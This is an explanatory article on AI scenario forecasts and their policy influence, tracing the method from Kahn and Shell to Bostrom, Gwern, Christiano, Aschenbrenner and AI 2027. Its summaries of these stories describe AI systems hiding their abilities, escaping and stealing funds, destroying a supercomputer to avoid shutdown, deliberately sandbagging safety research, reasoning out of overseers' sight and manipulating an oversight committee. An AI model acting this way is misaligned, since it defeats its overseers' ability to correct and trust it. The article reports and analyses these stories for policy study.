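# Scenario forecasts of advanced AI and their use in persuading policymakers

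## What a scenario forecast is and why people write them for governments

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of how the future could unfold, which its writers present as likely enough to plan for. Some people who want governments to act on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) write such stories, often dated month by month, where others would give a probability estimate, which is the chance that an event happens, usually by a given date. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. *AI 2027* follows the development of AI up to machines that outperform people at every task, and its readers included the US vice president. American nuclear strategists were writing scenarios by the early 1960s, and an oil company adopted the method around 1970. Many of today's arguments about the uses of scenarios began with these two groups.

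### One future told twice

Take an invented example. A forecaster could tell an official that there is a 20 percent chance that, by the end of 2029, AI systems will do all the research at a leading AI company without human researchers. Or the forecaster could write this:

> In March 2029, an AI company in California lets its newest system choose and run its own experiments, and the human researchers mostly read the results. By May, work that used to take the company a year takes three months. In June, a security engineer finds that someone abroad has copied the system. The company calls the White House, where the president's advisers ask whether they can order the company to stop training its next system. The lawyers take eleven days to answer, and by then the training is finished.

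The official learns from the single sentence how likely the forecaster thinks the event is, and by when. The official can compare the figure with other people's, track changes in it, and check in 2030 whether the event happened, but still doesn't know what to do about it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They write that someone who hears of a 20 percent chance learns little about whether any particular action would change it, and they give this as one reason why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts.

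The eleven days in the story give an official a specific problem to work on. The official can ask this week who has the authority to halt a training run, and why the answer should take so long. But the story doesn't show how likely any of its events are, or which details matter. The legal gap would remain without the theft, and California is irrelevant. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges both faults. A writer can't easily interrupt a narrative to note that the next event has a 38 percent chance, and readers who can't tell which details the story depends on may end up arguing over trivial ones.

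Each added detail also makes the whole story less probable, although readers often feel that it makes the story more probable (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy). In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses has value even when a given one is unlikely.

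### The terms that AI forecasters use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

Timelines depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also separate three things a forecaster may mean: that a capability exists somewhere in a laboratory, that many people use it, or that it has measurably changed the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Timelines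 also change over time. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers pool their forecasts, the central date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the definition of AGI used there is easier to meet than many others.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years. For a government, the speed of takeoff may matter more than the timeline, because it determines how much time there is to respond. The invented story above takes place at the start of a fast takeoff, when eleven days is too long for the lawyers to take. In a slow takeoff, they could take a year. The darker stories end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold power that humans cannot take back.

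Officials can also play through a scenario in a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis in which participants act as decision-makers and respond to events that the organisers announce. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes one that lasts four hours and takes 8 to 14 players, and lists congressional staffers among past participants. The exercise opens in April 2027 of the group's own scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs at a superhuman level and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their story that comes close to a robust prediction. Players therefore take such a system as given and spend all their time on how to respond to it. Most runs end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war.

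### From nuclear war to the price of oil

RAND began in 1946 as a research organisation under exclusive contract to the US Air Force. Its staff developed mathematical models of conflict, but the models handled human decisions badly, so the staff also staged war games in which people played generals on opposing sides. In *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, a history of the method, Hughes (2011) credits the RAND strategist Herman Kahn with borrowing the word "scenario" from the film industry. Kahn studied nuclear war, of which planners had almost no experience. He argued that by thinking through how such a war might start and proceed, they could find out which civil preparations would save more lives and which diplomatic moves would calm or inflame a crisis.

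Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Writing one forces analysts to settle details they could ignore in an abstract analysis, and gives them artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. Kahn knew that scenarios were persuasive but also lopsided, because they dramatise the possibilities they include and may do nothing for the rest. Some critics thought scenarios were dangerously remote from reality. Kahn replied that analysts did not use them to predict, and should not even limit themselves to the most probable course of events, because events have repeatedly unfolded in ways that few observers would have believed beforehand.

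AI 2027 states its goal as "predictive accuracy", so critics may fairly judge it by that standard. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It counts predictions as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, but notes that early developers such as Kahn would not have done so.

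Kahn had in mind an exploratory scenario, which people write to find out what could happen and to test plans against it. Governments still produce them. In June 2026 the British government's science office, GO-Science, published five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its staff picked the six uncertainties they judged most influential, combined them in different ways, and wrote up the results as contrasting narratives. They deliberately left out any policy response by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against each future. They also expect the real future to contain elements of all five, so readers are unlikely to mistake the set for a prediction.

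At the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, Pierre Wack put Kahn's method to a different use. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to get the attention of its most senior executives, and he did so by telling plausible stories about the world in which the company would have to operate. The first attempts failed. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls a respectable set of four futures, each internally consistent and quantified, that managers could not use to make decisions. He concluded that the goal of such exploratory scenarios "is not action but understanding".

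The planners then asked what each oil-producing country wanted. They found that no country had both large reserves and enough use for the money that pumping them would bring, so they expected supply to fall short of demand and the price to rise. In September 1972 they showed top management a family of scenarios built on that disruption, alongside a second family in which there was enough energy. They had designed the second family to look implausible when examined. In one of its members, the "three-miracles" scenario, Shell got the steady expansion it was counting on, but only if explorers found very large reserves in every region at once, producing countries willingly drained them to suit their customers, and no war or accident ever struck a system without spare capacity. Spelling out these conditions let managers see what their existing plans assumed.

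Wack chose these stories with his audience's beliefs in mind, which brings them close to advocacy. An advocacy scenario is one that people write to win support for a policy. Kahn describes part of the technique in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. The writer picks a future to reach or avoid and then asks what events could lead there, instead of extending present trends. Kahn thought the steps could be implausible if they drew attention to something unlikely but very important. French state planners of the 1950s and 1960s had gone further. Pierre Massé, who brought the approach into France's fourth national plan, wrote of "making desirable ends a powerful enough lever to act on the present", and the planners hoped that a shared picture of the future would get different parts of society working towards one goal.

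Some scenarios explore what might happen and others advocate a policy, and a reader cannot always tell which from the text. One useful sign is how the writer treats failure, since an advocate has a motive to pick a future in which the plan works, while someone who is exploring learns as much from one in which it collapses. The AI Futures Project calls AI 2027 descriptive, and announced that its next large scenario would be prescriptive, showing how its members think the US government should act. It defends prescriptive scenarios as a way to test a policy as well as argue for it. For example, a writer who turns the aim of beating China to AGI into a story has to decide what the United States does with a one-year lead, whether that is sabotage, a deal, or simply a year of fast economic growth. The group admits that a plausible story with a happy ending does not prove a policy good, but treats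 such a story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid.

Governments already use scenarios to plan for uncertain events. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, grave and demanding, and the RAND study recommends treating AGI the same way. The AI Futures Project defends its own work with the same comparison. The comparison holds only in part, because a defence ministry keeps many scenarios, while a busy official may read just one about AI. The AI Futures Project itself says that over-reliance on a single scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one.

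### The most likely year and the median year

A story needs a date, while a forecaster's real belief covers many possible dates. Suppose that a forecaster holds these views about AGI (the numbers are invented):

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8% | 8% |
| 2029 | 15% | 23% |
| 2030 | 10% | 33% |
| 2031 | 7% | 40% |
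| 2032 | 5% | 45% |
| 2033 | 4% | 49% |
| 2034 | 3% | 52% |
| Later, or never | 48%, with no single year above 3% | |

The mode, or modal year, is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, which here is 2029. The median is the year in which the total chance of arrival reaches 50 percent, here 2034. The median is five years later because the chances are highest in the early years and then decline slowly over many later ones. A scenario set in 2029 would depict this forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster sees a 77 percent chance that AGI arrives after 2029 or never.

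In technology forecasts, the possible delays are often much longer than the possible time savings. A step expected to take one year can overrun by five, but it cannot finish five years early. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will therefore tend to reach the end of the scenario too soon, because each possible delay is unlikely but some delay is almost certain.

AI 2027 has the same gap between its date and its writers' medians. At publication, 2027 was their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that when the group issued new estimates, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with a newer figure based on medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed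 its earlier medians prominently. A journalist could make the same mistake with the table above and report a five-year delay even though the forecaster had changed nothing.

### Read, cited, acted on

People who write scenarios for governments want results, but claims about their influence conflate three things that need different evidence: that an official read the scenario, cited it, or acted differently because of it. The official's own word or a good news report can establish that they read it. A citation in a speech, hearing or document shows that the official found the scenario useful, though perhaps only to support a view they already held, and people do cite things they haven't read. Showing that the official acted differently requires identifying a decision and giving some reason to think it would have been different without the scenario.

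Shell's experience shows that people can listen to a scenario forecast without acting on it. After the 1972 presentation, the company briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries on the coming disruption and how it would affect their inflation and balance of payments. Hughes reports that Shell urged them to cut consumption together, without success. Wack and his colleagues concluded that governments would react only after the event, and the oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Inside Shell, where the planners had much easier access, the second tier of management attended unusually long meetings and seemed grateful for them. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard.

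## Stories of AI takeover written before 2025

The people who wrote the first modern stories of AI takeover were mostly academics and machine-learning researchers. They wrote for one another or for the general public, whereas Shell's planners could meet the people they hoped to persuade. Between 2014 and 2024 they worked out much of the plot that later scenario forecasts reuse, including an AI that hides its abilities until it can win and a race between the United States and China.

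### Takeovers that last days

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom included a short takeover story in *Superintelligence* (2014), a long book of argument. Researchers build an AI that can improve its own design. It eventually becomes better at this work than they are, and each improvement speeds up the next. Because humans could still switch it off, the AI plans to pretend to be harmless until it has the means to win, and then it attacks. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". He wanted to show that good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of safety, since a hostile AI would behave as well as a friendly one until it was powerful enough to win.

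The story depends on one project getting far ahead of the rest. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces to his book. The leading project could gain that advantage before its rivals notice if takeoff lasts days, but they have time to catch up if it lasts decades.

Bostrom's book sold well. According to an Observer column reposted by Relaciones Internacionales – Comunicación Internacional, critics objected that he had a simplistic idea of intelligence, expected superintelligent machines too soon and offered no credible solutions. The complaint about timing now looks weak. Bostrom reported surveys in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, and the Metaculus forecast for AGI is now earlier than that. His picture of a secret project racing ahead looks less accurate,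 because companies released their chatbots early and hundreds of millions of people used them while they still made elementary mistakes. Elon Musk was one link between the book and officials. He recommended it publicly in August 2014, and in July 2017 he urged a meeting of American state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. But Musk had other reasons to worry, and he gave the governors his own warning rather than retelling Bostrom's story.

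*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story in which an AI does what its owners want. A secret group inside a technology company builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing better AI. It earns the group money from online piecework and then from animated films. The group prefers films to computer games because a game is software, and Prometheus could hide a means of escape in it. The profits pay for front companies, then for news channels and political campaigns, until the group in effect governs the world. Tegmark wanted readers to discuss which future they would choose, and the rest of the book compares several, including some in which Prometheus escapes. The story is a useful corrective to Bostrom's because the safety precautions work and the public still loses its say. Barack Obama put *Life 3.0* on his list of favourite books of 2018, almost two years after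 he left office.

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, tried to show that a takeover could happen within days using only techniques that researchers already knew. In the story, a researcher at an invented company starts a routine experiment and goes out drinking. Overnight, the AI forms a concept of itself as an agent whose reward is a number on a computer. It has read old web pages about Clippy, an AI that seizes power to make paperclips, and notices the resemblance to its own situation. It works out that it could score far higher than ever by taking over the computers that hold its reward, so it breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

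Gwern's AI moves quickly because it cannot tell whether anyone has noticed its escape. If someone has, a technician could delete the only copy before a slower plan succeeded. By Sunday it has stolen several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency, rented computers with the money, and found a flaw that lets it into about a billion devices. By the following Friday it matches the best human minds at almost everything.

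Two details in the story would interest a regulator. The first is an international agreement that requires companies to report large training runs. The researcher stays below its limit of 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, to avoid a month's notice and an ethics review. The European Union's AI Act later set a similar threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Gwern's objection that a small, lucky run can be more dangerous than a large one applies to it too. The second is a government supercomputer that detects the attack and tells its overseers to press the shutdown button. They are middle managers without the authority to press it, so they order a second analysis, and the AI destroys the machine while they wait. The scene raises a real question about emergency powers, but the story is so full of in-jokes and references to technical papers that few officials could follow it without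 an adviser.

### A loss of control with no date

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not be a surprise attack by one malicious system. His story has no villain and hardly any events. It starts from the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. Trial and error can find ways to reduce reported crimes, but it is much worse at finding ways to prevent crime, because there is no reliable measure of success. Machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error far more powerful.

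In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable versions of the institutions' goals. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect on the world. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because most people are better off for a while. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Humans gradually lose the ability to steer society, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that this has happened.

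Christiano argues that the same world could also end suddenly. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because it gains influence by pleasing its trainers. Testing whether systems seem nice then favours those that are good at seeming nice. Christiano expects such systems to stay useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack, many of them stop cooperating at once, and machines ignore a general's order. This is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn that involves systems across an economy.

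For a government, Christiano's gradual version is harder to plan for than Gwern's disaster. Gwern's overseers fail to press a button in time, which better rules might fix. In Christiano's version, humans lose control over years, so a government would have no emergency to declare and would have to act while AI was still making its voters richer. Christiano left war and a very fast takeoff out of the main story so that readers could separate doubts about whether any risk exists from doubts about things that would make it worse. He conceded that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would shift back towards a sudden takeover, because AI would not have spread widely before the crisis.

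A story with no dates is also hard to check. Kokotajlo has since repeated an OpenAI employee's opinion that the company's product teams in effect train ChatGPT to keep users coming back, a goal that is the kind of measurable stand-in Christiano described. This is hearsay about one product, and it would fit many other accounts of how companies behave. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, although his technical research is a more likely reason for the appointment than his story.

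### The record of "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, liked Christiano's stories but wanted dates and numbers in them. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) includes some. He wrote the essay in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, for a workshop on short histories of the future. He described 2022 as plausibly as he could, then treated that year as settled and described 2023, and so on. He distrusted stories worked out backwards, as Kahn's sometimes were, because writers who know their ending arrange events to reach it.

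In the essay, chatbots become popular, excitement rises and fades, AI-written propaganda spreads, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful. The story ends there, without a takeover, because Kokotajlo found the next chapter hard to write. He later explained that an AI takeover happens in 2027 in his unfinished draft, and that he thought many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading.

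Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write AI 2027, compared the essay with events in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, then went through it with Kokotajlo year by year. Some of the dated claims came out as follows:

| Date in the essay | What the essay describes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
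| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI called Cicero played at about that level in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and have models run longer before answering | Broadly right; such models went on sale in late 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work | Right |
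| 2024 to 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories | Nothing on that scale |

Kokotajlo's prediction about Diplomacy was right in outline but wrong about the mechanism. He expected developers to get capable agents by training language models on games. They did get capable agents in 2025, but by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo also recalls that Cicero, the Diplomacy-playing system, did as well as people only when its opponents did not know they were playing an AI. He accepts that he was largely wrong about propaganda, although he thinks its true scale is hard to see from outside. The essay also assumes in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election.

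Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. The overall result is very good for a story that was never meant as a list of predictions. But Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, and the grades depend on the grader. For example, Spicer ranked the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, while Collier counted it as a miss.

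The essay's forecasting record helped Kokotajlo's career and made AI 2027 more credible. OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay appeared, and he produced AI 2027 after leaving. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it was informed partly by "previous forecasting successes". Alexander introduced AI 2027 by saying of the earlier essay that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing the exceptions. Collier finds parts of AI 2027 implausible and calls herself a moderate by instinct, but told Kokotajlo that his record made her nervous.

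Kokotajlo told Collier that the essay's record should count for "not zero, but not infinite either". The essay predicted the step from text predictors to chatbots and agents well, but its claims about politics and factories were less accurate. A takeover story depends not only on technical progress but also on what governments do and how fast anyone can build. There is also a selection effect, since people remember the 2021 forecaster who did well and seldom look up the others. Kokotajlo anticipated that objection, writing in 2021 that anyone who wanted to hold his errors against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from the same year.

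### Situational Awareness and the race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) for readers with power and money. He published the 165-page essay that June, two months after OpenAI fired him, and launched an investment fund based on the same ideas. Most of the essay is argument, but he also forecasts a series of events with dates. He predicts that machines will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and expects the US government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

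Aschenbrenner based these dates on growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. He estimated that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He thought hundreds of millions of AI systems working as researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less.

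The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* applies Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage to a state instead of a machine. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, in which a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology let the American coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 of its own people. If superintelligence can do decades of weapons research in a few years, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thinks China could still compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms, or the finished AI, from poorly guarded American companies.

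He then argues that a large lead in the race would make AI development safer. A country that is two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of takeoff to check that its systems are under control, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He calls hopes for a treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it and win within months. He therefore thinks America should get well ahead first and then impose rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

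Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on how China would respond while America is still building superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* shares his premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but reaches the opposite conclusion. China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence, it argues, and the two countries could be in conflict before either finished building it. Aschenbrenner's own claims strengthen this objection, since a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to act early. He might reply that China will race whatever America does, but his calculations about computing power don't support that prediction about the Chinese government.

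The essay's reputation for influence in Washington is stronger than the evidence for it. Fortune (2025) reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around, but names none of them. Ivanka Trump, who had been a White House adviser in her father's first term but held no office at the time, praised it on social media. In the discussion under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter guessed that her post mattered more than any official report because Donald Trump cares about personal loyalty, which is possible but speculative. There is firmer evidence that Dean Ball, who worked for some months in 2025 as an AI adviser at the White House, read the essay. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses Aschenbrenner's argument by name and leans against using the atomic bomb project as a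 model for AGI.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. People who credit Aschenbrenner's essay with changing policy usually cite this proposal. It came five months after the essay and resembles the government project he described, but no published evidence shows that the commissioners took the idea from him. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure and oversee such a programme, cites the commission, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay together.

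US policymakers were already concerned about technological competition with China before Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. Washington had restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and in May 2024 a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt published its own plan for winning a technological contest. *Eric Schmidt’s blueprint for US technology strategy* concludes that mainstream security circles were already moving in Aschenbrenner's direction, though his essay was probably influential too. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the technical half of the essay packaged what people inside the leading companies already believed. Aschenbrenner may have given officials better words for a policy they already favoured, but showing that he did more would require identifying a decision that the essay changed.

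Readers could also accept Aschenbrenner's argument for a race and ignore his calls for caution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, first thought that some general would read the essay and decide to act. He later worried that people who wanted faster AI development at any cost would use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the essay a road map for a new Cold War and accuses the technology industry of using fear of China to escape regulation. Aschenbrenner did, however, ask for tighter security and pauses at dangerous moments, both of which would constrain the companies.

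Parts of the forecast have held up so far. AI systems had overtaken many graduates on tests of mathematics, science and programming by 2026, while the predictions of AGI by 2027 and the government project are not yet due. China also proved competitive. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek alarmed American investors with its R1 model. But DeepSeek was a private company that had built R1 on limited funds and released it openly, whereas Aschenbrenner had emphasised state mobilisation and theft. His fund gained 47 percent in the first half of 2025 and grew to a reported $45 billion, then lost most of its value in July 2026. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026), the fund sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel and returned in August with a $400 million bet. The collapse hurt his standing as an investor, but it does not show that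 he is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

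## AI 2027: how it was written and what it predicts

Kokotajlo published AI 2027, the sequel to his 2021 essay, on 3 April 2025 with four co-writers. It includes the takeover he had left in his drafts. Lifland ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Alexander, the blogger, volunteered to rewrite the others' text in a livelier style. The story begins in mid-2025, reaches superintelligence in December 2027, and has two endings.

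### How the team wrote it

Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that the team wanted to fill this gap. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then what they thought would happen next, and so on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. According to the AI Futures Project, they were not aiming for a particular ending and arrived at the "race" ending, in which AI takes over. They later added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well. The slowdown ending is weaker as a forecast because they knew roughly how they wanted it to turn out.

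The team also extrapolated trends, ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and the technology itself. Forecasters can estimate from trends how much computing power a company will own in 2027, but exercises may help them anticipate things they can't extrapolate, such as how a president will react to a theft.

AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores until the end of 2026. After that, AI starts to speed up its own development. The team was least sure of this later part, which readers remember best, and thought events could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

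The AI Futures Project states that AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and an appendix repeats the point for the slowdown ending. The writers did not endorse what the scenario's characters do, but they did want to influence people. They hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

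### AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 centers on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and concentrates on building AI that helps with AI research. Each new system, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, helps build the next one faster.

The AI Futures Project measures this effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would make in a week and a half without it. The figure includes the time that experiments take, but covers only better algorithms, which the team thinks account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The speed of all progress is therefore roughly the average of the multiplier and 1:

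| Date in the story | Most advanced AI | Multiplier | Approximate speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 5.5 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 times |

These multipliers are much smaller than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. This is because OpenBrain soon runs short of computing power for experiments, and Agent-3 is still worse than the best people at choosing which experiments to run.

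A high multiplier also uses up the available improvements sooner. If ordinary research would hit its limits after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would hit them after 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore depends on how much room for improvement is left as well as on how fast AI can work through it.

### The theft, the discovery and the vote

In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain and short of chips. Chinese spies can probably steal a finished model only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for something better. They wait, and in February 2027 the spies use an insider's login to copy Agent-2 from 25 servers, a fragment from each, in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, which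 do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind, though it has less computing power and its research is moving more slowly.

OpenBrain also has a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals other than those its developers intended. OpenBrain has written rules for its models, including a rule to be honest, but its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a few areas where researchers can check the answers, a model that only appears honest scores as well as an honest one. This training leaves Agent-4 with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and with almost no concern for people. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

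In the scenario, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which is more efficient but stops researchers from reading their thoughts. AI 2027 concedes that the first AI to automate AI research may still reason in English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.

Agent-4 gains more power by staying where it is and seeming useful, so it doesn't try to escape as the AI in Gwern's story does. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research that could expose it. Agent-3, which tests it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks. Noise should make an AI worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was underperforming on purpose. Crude tools for reading its thoughts also show it thinking about deception and takeover more than its work requires, but these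 tools give false alarms. The team thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a real Agent-4.

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a pause would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

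In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which gives the committee whatever evidence will increase its members' trust. China, now also frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, and humans eventually lose control for good. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

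The best argument against pausing in October is that DeepCent is only two months behind, a gap that would be wider if spies had not stolen Agent-2 in February. An official who dislikes the race ending could therefore start by improving computer security in 2026 instead of waiting for the vote. But better security would not remove American competition. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, which the group considered closer to the real state of the industry. OpenBrain could then lose its lead by pausing, even if China were years behind.

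### The forecasts behind the dates

The team published supplements on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and the goals AI might develop. The dates in the story depend mainly on the timelines and takeoff supplements.

The timelines supplement predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. It uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, then finds the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. It calls this length the time horizon, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024.

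In AI 2027, the time horizon at 80 percent reliability starts at 30 minutes and has to reach a little over a year of human work. Going from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings. At four months each, they would end in spring 2029, 48 months after the story's publication. But AI 2027 assumes that each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before, so the 12 doublings take 23 months and end in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story.

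The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* takes that date as given and estimates what follows. The team guessed that humans working alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that is better than people at every part of AI research. They expected AI to make this work 5 times faster at the start and 25 times faster by the end, which cuts the time to about four months. If humans would need ten years instead, the same calculation gives a year. The short takeoff depends on guesses about how much work is left and how fast AI will do it, and nobody could test either guess in 2025.

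### A physicist's objection

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and objected above all to the assumption that doublings speed up. *The practical value of flawed models*, an earlier critique, shared this doubt and reported trying out the code with the probability of such growth set to about zero.

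If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 85 percent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in mid-2027. Raising the requirement from one year of human work to a thousand years would delay the superhuman coder by only three months, so this curve gives an early date almost regardless of how hard the job is. The full model was less extreme because it ran many simulations with different settings. Its median was 2028, and its most likely year was 2027.

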